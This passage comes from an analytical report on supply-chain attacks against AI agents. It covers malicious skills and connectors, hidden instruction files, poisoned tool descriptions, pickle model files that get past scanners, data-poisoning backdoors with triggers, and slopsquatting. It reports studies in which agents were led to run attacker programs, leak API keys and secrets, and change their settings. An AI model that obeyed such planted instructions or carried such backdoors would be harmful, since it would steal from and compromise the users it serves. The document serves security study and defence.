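The same model could behave very differently in different agents. GLM-5 ran the outside program in about half the cases in OpenClaw and almost never in Claude Code. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to Claude Code's restrictions on what programs may do. The restrictions can't be the whole explanation, because MiniMax-M2.7 got past them in 64.3% of cases. Liu and colleagues also report 30.56% as the lowest average rate of running the program, but GLM-5's average in their results is 25.88%.

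Liu and colleagues argue more broadly that models with more safety training are easier to deceive in this way, because that training teaches them to respect rules. They call this the "Alignment-Security Paradox". Their main evidence is that GPT-5.4 mini leaked the most secrets. But it ran the outside program less than half as often as MiniMax-M2.7, which leaked less partly because it misunderstood the task. In 48.6% of the theft cases, on average, MiniMax-M2.7 contacted the attacker's server but sent harmless or incomplete information, such as the computer's name. A simpler explanation is that GPT-5.4 mini was better at working out what a vague instruction meant. Three models are too few to decide between these explanations.

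The attack was also sensitive to wording. In one case, a model recognised the request as a disguised way to run remote code and stopped. The researchers then had another model rewrite the skills over five rounds, using 60 cases that had failed in Claude Code. In the best round, the outside program ran in 31.7% of these cases with GLM-5 and 18.3% with GPT-5.4 mini. In the third round, the rates fell to 5.0% and 1.7%. An attacker could keep the best version, as the researchers did, but would have to test it against the agent and model the victim uses. Two security scanners flagged none of the original 12 skills.

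### Impersonation on ClawHub

Both studies start with a skill that the victim has already installed. Real attackers first have to get it installed, commonly by impersonating a component people know or by publishing something harmless and changing it after people have adopted it. With connectors, an attacker can also write a misleading description so that the model chooses the malicious tool, and can put harmful content in the tool's replies to steer the agent. One attack can combine several of these methods.

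ClawHub is the community marketplace for OpenClaw, the agent that the malicious version of Cline installed. In early 2026 the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on the marketplace and classed 341 as malicious. Of these, 335 used nearly identical methods, so Koi attributed them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

The skills offered things OpenClaw users were likely to search for, such as cryptocurrency wallet trackers, video summaries and automatic updates. Another 29 had names similar to that of ClawHub's command-line tool, to catch people who mistyped it. A typical skill had professional documentation whose prerequisites section told the reader to install a helper program first. On Windows, the program came in a password-protected archive that antivirus programs could not scan. On a Mac, the reader had to paste a command into the terminal, which downloaded a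 program that stole passwords, browser data and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

This method works whether an agent or its owner follows the instructions. Koi describes users who carried out the steps themselves, so the attack deceived a person and didn't need a flaw in the model. A few skills outside the main campaign relied on code instead. Two of them contained a working search tool for a prediction market, but one line among hundreds gave the attacker control of the computer whenever someone ran a search. A reviewer who checked only the installation steps would have missed that line.

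By 16 February the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills. Koi's count of malicious skills had more than doubled to 824, but their share had fallen from about 12% to under 8%. Bitdefender estimated that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the platform's first weeks were malicious, according to Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks. The companies examined different sets of skills at different times and may have defined "malicious" differently.

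These percentages don't show how many people installed a malicious skill. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes one that posed as the official command-line tool. ClawHub removed it on 3 February, but Snyk found a variant still available, with nearly 100 installations. That is few compared with the hundreds of malicious listings, many of which may have had few or no users. Attackers can easily publish more listings, so the number of listings reflects their effort more than the harm.

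### Harmful changes after adoption

The connector postmark-mcp let AI assistants send email through Postmark, an email delivery service. A software engineer with no connection to the company copied the code of Postmark's own connector from GitHub and published it on npm under the same name. Koi reports that the first 15 versions of the copy worked as users expected. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September 2025, added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address on the engineer's server. Koi and others describe the copy as the first malicious MCP connector found in real use.

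The assistant's model called the connector to send an email. The connector sent it and returned a normal reply, which gave no sign of the theft. The theft took place entirely in the connector's code, so a defence against prompt injection would have found no injected text to block. The attacker also did not need to search for valuable files, because he received the emails, which could include password resets, invoices and internal memos.

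Koi estimates that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen a day, but admits that this is a rough guess. It assumed that 20% of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use and counted each of those as an organisation. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* gives just over 1,643 downloads in total before the package disappeared from npm. If that is right, downloads cannot have stayed near 1,500 a week for long. Some downloads would also have been of harmless earlier versions, and one organisation can download a package many times.

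Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates Koi's report to 25 September, eight days after the malicious release. The developer did not answer Koi's questions but deleted the package. Existing copies could still forward email until their users removed them. According to Paubox, Postmark said the package was not its own and its services were unaffected.

#### The skills.sh campaign

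A larger campaign in July 2026 used the same combination of impersonation and delay. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, published in August, traces it to an account called karli-paperclip. On 2 July the account copied the whole source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, to a GitHub organisation with a similar name. Paperclip comes with a set of useful skills, and by 5 July unmodified copies of them were on skills.sh, the registry that the cloud company Vercel runs. On 11 July the attacker added a malicious setup document to seven folders. The skills ranked eighth on the registry's trending list that day.

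The attacker exploited the way agents load skills in stages. The main files described ordinary tasks, and the harmful step was in the setup document, which the agent would open only when it had to install or start Paperclip. Several skills directed the agent to another skill in the family, which referred to the setup document, so a user could read the skill they had chosen and find nothing wrong. The setup document described the attacker's copy as the only supported way to install Paperclip and warned against the genuine package. It also told the agent to download and run a program that searched more than 100 locations for cloud keys, publishing credentials and other secrets.

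The same attacker published two malicious packages on PyPI. Researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, but PyPI continued to record downloads of both until 26 July. The skills stayed available for three weeks after they turned malicious. Zenity Labs found them on 1 August while analysing a batch of skills for a conference talk, and Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of its report.

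The skills showed a combined total of more than 1.7 million installs when they were removed. This total counts installations rather than people, includes installs from before 11 July, and adds together skills that refer to one another and shared a single repository. Zenity Labs noticed that several individual counters stood near 300,000. The leading group had six skills, so about 300,000 installations of the whole group would roughly account for the total. This is an inference from the displayed figures, and some of those installations may have been automated or repeated.

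Installing a skill also did not mean that the malicious program ran, because an agent that never had to set up Paperclip had no reason to open the document. Zenity Labs advises users to treat a machine as compromised if the program ran, and otherwise to investigate. The headline of TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* overstates the evidence. The article itself reports that Zenity Labs could not say how many people fell victim, and that the researchers also found dozens of other dangerous skills and hundreds of reserved but empty names, which attackers could fill later.

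### Instruction files planted by packages

TrapDoor, a campaign from May 2026, used ordinary software packages to reach the instruction files of coding assistants. Expert Insights' *TrapDoor Crypto Stealer Targets AI Developers in Coordinated Campaign* (2026) reports that the security company Socket found more than 34 malicious packages on npm, PyPI and Crates.io (the Rust registry). The packages were disguised as developer tools and security scanners, with names aimed at people who work on cryptocurrency and AI.

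Like many other malicious packages, these stole credentials directly. They also planted altered instruction files for two coding assistants, Cursor and Claude Code. According to getcommit.dev, the added instructions used zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen. A developer who opened the file would see only its normal text, but the assistant would also receive the hidden text. The hidden text was an instruction to run a "security scan" that collected secrets from the computer and sent them to the attacker.

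An altered instruction file can stay in the project after the developer deletes the package that planted it, and the assistant will load it again in every new session. If the developer shares the project, colleagues receive the file without installing the malicious package. Phoenix Security's *TrapDoor Supply Chain Campaign* also reports that the attacker proposed changes to real projects, including the agent framework LangChain. The planted files show what the attacker attempted, but they do not show that any assistant followed them. Stolen credentials from an affected machine would not prove this either, because the packages also stole credentials without help from an AI tool.

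Accounts of the campaign disagree on some details. Phoenix Security dates the earliest file to 19 May, and getcommit.dev dates the first wave of packages to 22 May. Both report 384 versions, but Phoenix Security's figures for the three registries add up to 351. Expert Insights refers to "versions and artifacts", so the 384 may include other kinds of file.

### Misleading descriptions and harmful replies

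Users installed the postmark-mcp connector to send email, so its tool descriptions didn't need to mislead the model. An attacker whose tool competes with others can write its description to make the model prefer it. *A2M* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated method that writes such descriptions and then uses the tool's replies to steer the agent.

In the first stage, a language model writes names and descriptions that present the tool as, for example, official, urgent or able to do everything the task needs. The method tests each one on an agent and keeps those that lead the agent to call the tool. In the second stage, the method generates a tool reply that looks like normal output but directs the agent towards the attacker's goal. When an attempt fails, a model reads the record of the agent's steps, identifies what went wrong and rewrites the tool. This search cost about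 $3 per combination of task and goal.

The researchers used LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 everyday tasks with 527 tools from 70 connectors. They developed the attack on the model GLM-4.6 and then tried the finished tools on four other models. The table shows how often the agent fully did what the attacker wanted, in per cent.

| Model | Sent an API key to the attacker's tool | Added the attacker's connector to its settings | Failed the user's task |
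|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 92.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 35.1 | 28.9 | 56.1 |
| Qwen3-Max | 18.9 | 23.7 | 48.8 |
| Kimi-K2-0905 | 10.8 | 10.5 | 39.0 |
| GPT-5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.0 |

The averages are 74.4% for GLM-4.6 and 24.5% for the other four models. A fourth goal was to waste the user's money by trapping the agent in repeated calls. These calls raised costs to 32.4 times the normal level on GLM-4.6 but only 2.7 times on the others. Much of the attack's strength therefore came from tuning it to one model.

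GPT-5 called the malicious tool in 64.9% to 76.3% of tasks, depending on the goal, but never leaked the key or changed the settings. Getting an agent to choose a tool is evidently much easier than getting it to act against its user. The call can still do harm even if the agent ignores the tool's harmful reply, because it may already have passed private data to the attacker's tool.

The test's design probably helped the attacker. The agent received the tools relevant to each task directly, whereas in practice it might have to find them in a large library. In the cost test, the malicious tool also replaced a genuine one, so it had one fewer competitor. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary the competing tools systematically and tested only one agent design.

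The last column of the table calls for the most caution, because GLM-4.6 completed only 68.3% of the tasks even without an attack. Another language model judged whether the malicious tool had caused a failure, and it may have blamed the tool for some failures that would have happened anyway. This problem is less likely to affect the results for leaked keys and changed settings, because agents do not normally do these things by accident.

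### Why laboratory success rates do not measure real attacks

A laboratory success rate measures what happens after the researchers have put a malicious component in front of an agent. In practice, several other things have to happen first. Someone has to publish the component, a user has to install it, and a task has to bring the agent to the harmful part. For one user and one malicious component, the chance of harm is roughly

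P(harm) = P(installed) × P(reached, if installed) × P(success, if reached)

and the experiments estimate only the last term. If one user in 10,000 installed a malicious skill and half of them gave the agent a task that led to the harmful instruction, a success rate of 60% would mean harm to three users in 100,000. The first two figures in this example are invented, because nobody has measured them.

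Schmotz and colleagues chose their 202 test cases to cover many kinds of harm rather than sampling real attacks, and a different selection could have produced a higher or lower average. Real conditions could also raise or lower the success rate. Liu and colleagues note that a company's network controls might block a theft that succeeded in their containers. Schmotz and colleagues expect that an attacker who tailored an instruction to one task and one agent could do better than their simple attacks.

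So far, attackers have mostly used methods that depend less on the model's judgement. The ClawHub campaign relied on fake prerequisites, postmark-mcp on one line of code, and the skills.sh campaign on an explicit command in a setup document. TrapDoor's hidden "security scan" most resembles the plain-language attacks tested in the laboratory, but its packages also carried conventional malware. The experiments are more useful for comparing models, agents and attack methods than for estimating the number of victims. Such an estimate would require records of which machines sent data to the attackers' servers, which registry install counts and benchmarks don't include.

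## Tampered models and training data

Developers who don't want to use a provider's hosted model can download a model from a public registry such as Hugging Face, where anyone with an account can publish one. An attacker can hide code in the model's file that runs as soon as a program opens it. An attacker can also train the model to misbehave when its input contains a chosen cue. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and a file can be safe to open even if the model in it has one.

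*Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, lists both hidden code in model files and learned backdoors under "malicious AI models", and says such models can recognise security measures and adapt to them. Hidden code may check what machine it is on, as other malware does, but it doesn't need the model's abilities to do so. The two attacks also need different defences. A file scanner can find hidden code but not a learned backdoor. Further training may weaken a backdoor, but it comes too late to stop code that has already run.

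### Model files that run code

A trained model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Python programs have often saved these numbers with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing almost any kind of object. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding the object, which can make Python import and call a function. Legitimate files need this, for instance to rebuild a table of numbers. But Python does not check that the function is appropriate, so an attacker can name one that runs a system command. The command runs while the file loads, with the permissions of the program loading it, and the model may work normally afterwards.

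Weight-only formats avoid this problem. A safetensors file contains the weights and a header with the name, type, shape and position of each tensor. The format has no instruction for calling a function. But some models also come with Python scripts that the user has to run, and those can be malicious whatever format the weights are in.

Many models still use pickle, so registries and companies scan the files. PickleScan reads a file's instructions and, according to The Hacker News (2025), compares them with a blocklist of imports known to be dangerous. A blocklist catches only the functions that someone has already listed. An allowlist, which permits only approved functions, would also stop unfamiliar attacks, but it would reject harmless models that use an unlisted function.

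A scanner can also miss malicious code because it reads a file differently from the program that loads it. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) describes three critical flaws that the security company found in PickleScan. In one, an attacker could give an ordinary pickle file an extension normally used by PyTorch, a machine-learning library. PickleScan relied on the extension rather than the contents and passed the file as safe. JFrog's *PickleScan Bypass via File Extension Mismatch* (2025) lists versions up to 0.0.30 as affected and 0.0.31 as fixed. Another flaw involved checksums, which reveal whether a file is damaged. SC Media's *AI models threatened by critical PickleScan zero-days* reports that PyTorch overlooks checksum errors in an archive, so it could load a corrupted archive that contained malicious code.

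Attackers have used malicious model files in practice. *ShadowPickle* (2026), a paper on evading scanners, cites a 2024 report of more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face and 2025 reports of files with a broken pickle format. Python carries out a pickle's instructions in order, so code near the start can run before Python reaches the broken part. *PickleBall* (2025), which proposes a safer way to load such files, cites similar discoveries going back to 2023. These reports count files, which do no harm until someone loads them.

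### How a model learns a backdoor

Developers first pretrain a language model on a huge collection of text, much of it from the public web, and then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples to follow instructions or use tools. An attacker who can add examples at either stage can pair a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, with the behaviour they want. Training on these poisoned examples adjusts the model's weights so that the behaviour becomes more likely after the trigger. The other examples don't contain the trigger, so the model still learns to behave normally without it.

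Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, express the attacker's aim for an agent as a rule with two cases:

π(o) = π†(o) if t ∈ o, and π\*(o) otherwise

Here, o is what the agent currently sees, such as a web page or a tool's reply, and t is the trigger. The agent follows its normal behaviour π\* unless the trigger appears, in which case it follows the malicious behaviour π†. This rule exists only as an effect of the model's weights, not as code in the file, so a scanner that looks for dangerous instructions won't detect it.

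Ordinary tests almost never include a backdoor's trigger, so a company could try an agent on 10,000 customer requests without finding the backdoor. Chu notes that such backdoors survive standard functional testing for this reason. Test results can even make a tampered model look attractive. In one of Boisvert and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on partly poisoned data raised an agent's success rate at its normal tasks from 22.6% to 43.8%, because most of the data was useful.

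Testing is harder still if the user changes the model afterwards. Many users quantize a model, which means storing its weights less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware. *AGENTQ* (2026) studies agent backdoors that depend on this step. A reviewer who tests only the original version has not tested the model the user runs.

### The 250-document study

Earlier research on pretraining usually assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, with researchers from Oxford and ETH Zurich.

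The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The main runs used about 20 tokens (word fragments) of text per weight, so the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers also trained the two smallest models on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

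Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish whenever it saw the trigger. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and treated a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but 100 documents were too few at any size. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Poisoning 0.1% of the tokens would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the extra clean text in their training data.

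Anthropic describes gibberish as a "low-stakes" behaviour. The researchers chose it partly because they could measure it after pretraining without fine-tuning the model. They also ran smaller experiments with other behaviours. In one, they continued pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter model to teach it to switch from English to German. In another, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. In both, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data. Llama's results barely changed when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

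Davies and Gal (2025), two of the co-authors, say in a short summary, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, that the result holds "regardless of model size". The researchers showed this only for models of up to 13 billion weights, and it is unknown whether the pattern continues in larger ones. They also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant. Survival cannot be assumed, because further clean training slowly weakened the German backdoor.

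An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Anthropic considers this the main obstacle, and points out that someone who could guarantee that one web page was included could make that page longer. This may not be very hard, though. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Nicholas Carlini and others that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens.

### From gibberish to commands

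A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested two of these open questions, survival and harmful actions, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent that works through a computer's command line, using only clean data in three further stages: fine-tuning on examples, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks.

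The backdoor made the agent download a script from the attacker's web address and run it. The attacker could change that script at any time without modifying the model again. Hu and colleagues compared two triggers. The first was made of ten rare characters, which the attacker would have to place where the agent would read them. The second was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally, so someone at a company with such paths could set off the backdoor with a routine request.

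Hu and colleagues also compared two kinds of poisoned document. Some demonstrated the behaviour in a made-up conversation between a user and an assistant, while others stated it as a fact, such as a note about a software fix mentioning that a certain path goes with running the script. Stating the behaviour as a fact worked far better. In the largest model, with file paths as the trigger, it had a success rate of 92.7%, against 3.2% for demonstrations. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations can overwrite a pattern of replies more easily than something the model has learned as a fact.

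The table shows the results for stated rules after all three stages of clean training, in per cent.

| Weights in the model | File path as trigger | Rare characters as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 10.5 |

These rates count a prompt as a success if the agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

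1 − (1 − p)³²

If the probability of success were the same for every prompt, about 8% per attempt would be enough to reach 92.7%, so this figure does not mean that the agent obeyed the trigger 92.7% of the time. The measure makes sense for an attacker who needs to succeed only once against a tool that many people use.

Clean training did little to remove the backdoor. In the largest model, the attack's success rate with file paths was 92.0% after the first stage of clean training and 92.7% after the last. Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor either. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned ones. On one set of ordinary command-line tasks, the poisoned agents never produced the malicious command.

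These results do not show that 250 documents are enough to make an agent run malicious commands. A share of 0.1% came to about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500, the attack's success rate on the largest model with the rare-character trigger fell to 1.4% in a single training run. They did not try the stronger file-path trigger with so few documents. They also trained every model on the same amount of data, so the experiment shows that larger models were more vulnerable, but not how the number of documents needed changes as models and datasets grow together.

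Researchers disagree about whether defenders could find the poison. Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defence, because the attacker has to act first and the defender can then inspect the data and the model. Hu and colleagues reply that their stated rules look like ordinary technical writing, so a filter has little to detect. That seems right for a single document, but half a million documents that all mention running a script from the same address would be easier to spot as a group, at least for a developer who searched for repeated addresses.

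### Poisoned examples for agents

An attacker needs far fewer examples at the fine-tuning stage, where the dataset is smaller and closer to the agent's eventual work. Boisvert and colleagues studied attackers who could supply some of the fine-tuning examples, publish a model that already had a backdoor, or control a website or tool that another agent used while collecting examples. In the main experiments, the backdoor made the agent send private user data to an outside server.

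The researchers used two benchmarks. In τ-Bench (tau-bench), agents handle customer service requests with tools, and in WebArena they carry out tasks on websites. When the attacker supplied examples directly, leaks rose sharply once the number of examples passed a threshold. On τ-Bench, a model with 7 billion weights did not learn to leak data from 40 poisoned examples, but it leaked data in 1.0% of tasks after 80 and in 97.1% after 100.

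In the third kind of access, the attacker poisons the training data without having access to the dataset. To save money, developers commonly let a powerful "teacher" agent work through many tasks and then fine-tune a cheaper model on the records. If the teacher obeys a prompt injection on a website, the record becomes a poisoned example, and the cheaper model learns to obey the same text. The trigger in these tests was the injection itself, so the poisoning only made an ordinary prompt injection succeed more often. It raised the success rate from 17% to 100% on τ-Bench and from 41% to 91.7% on WebArena.

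An earlier attack, BadAgent, also poisoned fine-tuning data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that BadAgent used at most 500 malicious examples, but that these made up half of the data in its main experiments. The table compares the attacks.

| Study | Attacker's access | Poisoned share | Success rate | Effect of later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
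| Hu and colleagues | Web text for pretraining | 0.1% | 92.7% or 10.5%, depending on the trigger (at least once in 32 attempts) | Rates already include three clean stages |
| Boisvert and colleagues | Fine-tuning examples | 2.5% on τ-Bench, 1% on WebArena | 97.1% and 99.1% | With 5% poison on τ-Bench, reinforcement learning left the rate at 99.6% |
| Boisvert and colleagues | A published model | 50% on τ-Bench, 25% on WebArena | Tested after later training | Above 90% and 100% after clean fine-tuning |
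| Boisvert and colleagues | Websites or tools visited by a teacher agent | 5% on τ-Bench, 2.3% on WebArena | 100% and 91.7% | Not reported |
| BadAgent | Fine-tuning examples | 50% | Over 85% | Generally above 90% after clean fine-tuning |

The results for published models need some caution because Boisvert and colleagues created those backdoors with very large shares of poisoned data, and a weaker backdoor might not last as well. The reinforcement learning result comes from a model with only 5% poisoned data and is explained by the reward, which depended on whether the agent completed the task. An agent can complete a task while leaking the user's data, so the leak was never penalised.

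Boisvert and colleagues also tried to detect the poisoned data with four guardrail models, which are built to flag unsafe content. On the directly poisoned WebArena data, the most sensitive model caught 7.5% of malicious examples and wrongly flagged 9.3% of harmless ones. On the data from compromised websites, AprielGuard caught 69.3% of malicious examples with no false alarms, which would leave about 380 of the 1,242 poisoned examples. The researchers consider this enough for an attack, but their own results make that less certain, because with directly supplied examples the attack barely worked with 225 and almost always worked with 454.

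Another defence looked for unusual patterns in the model's internal activity. It flagged every attack, but also 97% of harmless tasks on τ-Bench and all of them on WebArena.

### Removing an unknown backdoor

Clean examples don't contain the trigger, so training on them puts little pressure on the model to change its response to the trigger. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested a more direct method for defenders who don't know the trigger. The defender installs a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that the unknown backdoor disappears too.

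In 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, installing the defender's backdoor erased about 56% of the attacker's original backdoors. Some of the others remained unchanged or in a weaker form, and in some cases the attacker's trigger set off the defender's behaviour instead. Training the model to ignore the known trigger then removed almost all the remaining backdoors. In 35 of 40 detailed tests, the original attack's success rate fell below 5%. Backdoors were harder to erase when the attacker had installed several at once.

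This is the most encouraging result for defenders, but the backdoors may have been unusually easy to remove. Huang and colleagues installed them by fine-tuning and had each model print a set phrase when it recognised a trigger, to measure recognition separately from the harmful action. A real attacker would have no reason to add such a phrase. The researchers also found traces of the original trigger inside a model that was behaving normally again. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on backdoors from pretraining, such as those of Hu and colleagues.

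### Learned backdoors outside the laboratory

None of these studies reports a confirmed attack on real users through a learned backdoor. In the experiments, the researchers themselves poisoned the models. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviews 284 attacks on agents and treats backdoors as one of eight classes, but it includes laboratory demonstrations as well as incidents, so a separate class does not mean that criminals have used backdoors. Malicious model files, by contrast, have appeared repeatedly on public registries.

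The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that none exist, because a learned backdoor is much harder to prove than malicious code in a model file. An investigator with a malicious pickle file can point to the instruction that runs the attacker's code. If the backdoor is learned, the investigator has only the weights, and needs the trigger or the poisoned training data to show that someone added the behaviour deliberately. Even a log of an agent leaking data after reading a web page may not prove there is a backdoor, since an untampered model can also follow instructions injected through a page. To distinguish the two, the investigator would have to give the same page to the suspect model and a clean copy many times and compare how often each leaks data.

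## How AI assistants come to install malicious packages

An assistant can install malware even if nobody has tampered with its model. Many programming tasks call for a package that the project doesn't have yet, and the assistant has to choose one from the millions on npm and PyPI. An attacker can exploit this by registering a name that models tend to invent, or by publishing a working package that looks ideal for the task.

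### How an assistant chooses a package

A model that doesn't look anything up predicts package names from patterns in its training data, as it does the rest of its answer. This usually works for popular packages, whose names appear often in that data. For a less common task, the model may produce a name that merely sounds right.

The name may also belong to a different package. Python programs can load a package under a different name from the one in the registry. For example, they load tabula-py, which extracts tables from PDF files, as "tabula". Schipper (2026) warns in *Slopsquatting* that a model asked for a tool to extract PDF tables may therefore recommend installing "tabula". PyPI has a package of that name, but it formats text tables and was last released in November 2012.

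An assistant with web search can look for a suitable package, but it then depends on what the pages it finds recommend, as did the agent that found a library through a blog post about hotel discounts. Search does not rule out invented names either. Trend Micro tested coding agents that could reason and search the web, and still found a recommended Python module that was not on PyPI.

Official documentation can also name packages that don't exist. In *npx Confusion*, the security researcher Charlie Eriksen recounts following the instructions for MikroORM, a database library, in July 2025. They included an npx command, which downloads and runs an npm package in one step, for a package that nobody had registered. Some websites now publish files called llms.txt to guide AI agents, and these can contain the same mistake. According to The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in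 under an hour, researchers find* (2026), researchers registered a package name that such documentation already mentioned, and a Fortune 500 company's coding agent contacted their server in less than an hour.

A developer can look up a suggested package before installing it, but loses that chance if the assistant installs packages without review. The loss may be smaller than it seems, because Eriksen admits he would have approved the MikroORM command if the package had existed. The prompt would have shown him only a name and a version number.

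An agent working alone also gets little warning from the registry. If it tries to install a package that doesn't exist, it receives an error and can try something else. Once an attacker has registered the name, the same command installs the malicious package without an error, and the agent continues with its task.

### Invented package names

Registering package names that AI models invent is called slopsquatting. Root.cz's *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem* credits the term to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation, who coined it in April 2025 by combining "AI slop" with "typosquatting", the registration of misspelled names.

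Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) made the first large measurement in *We Have a Package for You!*. They gave 16 models questions from the programming site Stack Overflow and tasks based on the descriptions of popular packages, and collected 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. They took package names from any installation commands in the answers and asked each model which packages its code needed. A name counted as invented if it was missing from January 2024 lists of all PyPI and npm packages.

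The models named packages 2.23 million times, and in 19.7% of those cases the package did not exist. The three commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT series, averaged 5.2%, while the 13 open models, which anyone can download, averaged 21.7%. The overall rate therefore reflects the open models, seven of which had 7 billion weights or fewer, more than the commercial assistants that most companies buy.

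Most of the invented names were not misspellings. In Python, only 13.4% were within two characters of a real package's name, while 37.9% differed by three to five characters and 48.6% by at least six. The Python names also included real JavaScript package names (8.7%). Root.cz, citing Aikido, says that 38% were blends of two real names, but this seems to be a misreading of the 37.9% figure, since Spracklen and colleagues measured only how many characters differed.

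Checking that a package exists does not protect against slopsquatting, because the attacker registers a package under the invented name. Schipper looked up four names that a paper published in August 2026 had given as examples of invented packages and found all four on PyPI. Waiting periods and approved registries are better suited to this problem because neither relies on a package's existence as proof that it is safe.

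### Whether newer models invent fewer names

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five newer models the prompts from the Spracklen study and checked the package names they produced against the live registries. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested small open models. The table shows what share of the packages named in each test did not exist.

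| Test | Models | Invented, in per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Spracklen and colleagues | Three GPT models | 5.2 on average; lowest 3.59 |
| Spracklen and colleagues | 13 open models | 21.7 on average; lowest 13.63 |
| Churilov | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63 |
| Churilov | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09 |
| Churilov | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77 |
| Churilov | DeepSeek V3.2 (open) | 4.80 |
| Churilov | GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02 |
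| *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses* | Eight models, including small open ones (Python only) | 24.7 |

The rate at which commercial models invent package names has barely changed. The best open models have caught up with them. One of these, DeepSeek V3.2, is far larger than the open models in the 2024 study, so its lower rate may be due as much to size as to progress. Small open models still do badly, and one with 1.5 billion parameters invented 48,330 of the 100,896 packages it named.

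Small differences between these figures mean little, because the researchers counted in different ways. Churilov included names from the lines of code that load packages, whereas Spracklen and colleagues avoided those lines because the names in them often differ from the registry's. The 2024 prompts have also been public since January 2025, so newer models may have seen them in training, which would lower their measured rates. The ranking of models also depends on the measure. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest share of invented packages but the lowest share of answers containing one (2.15%), partly because it gave no usable code for 31.51% of the prompts.

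Studies also differ in what they count as an invented package. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses*, the Python rate rises from 24.7% to 32.3% if modules that come with Python are counted as invented. *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) also counts real packages that first appeared after a model's training data ends, since the model could not have learned about them. This definition is useful because it includes names that an attacker has already registered. Root.cz reports that the rates in that study ranged from 0.22% to 46%.

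Models do even worse in Go, a language that identifies many packages by their web addresses. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) found that more than half of the GitHub addresses the models it tested gave for Go packages were invented. An attacker could claim such an address only if the account name in it were still available.

In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses*, giving a model information about real packages before it answered reduced the rate of invented package names from 24.7% to 11.5%. Further training can reduce the rate more. Spracklen and colleagues lowered it from 16.14% to 2.66% in one DeepSeek model, but the model's score on a standard programming test fell from 51.4% to 25.3%. Churilov did not test agents that look packages up, so his rates may be too high for those agents.

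### Why repetition matters more than the error rate

An attacker has to register a name before the victim's assistant invents it. The expected number of installations from one registered name is

N × p × q

where N is the number of requests to the model, p is the chance that an answer contains that particular name, and q is the chance that someone or something then installs the package. The model's overall error rate does not appear in this formula.

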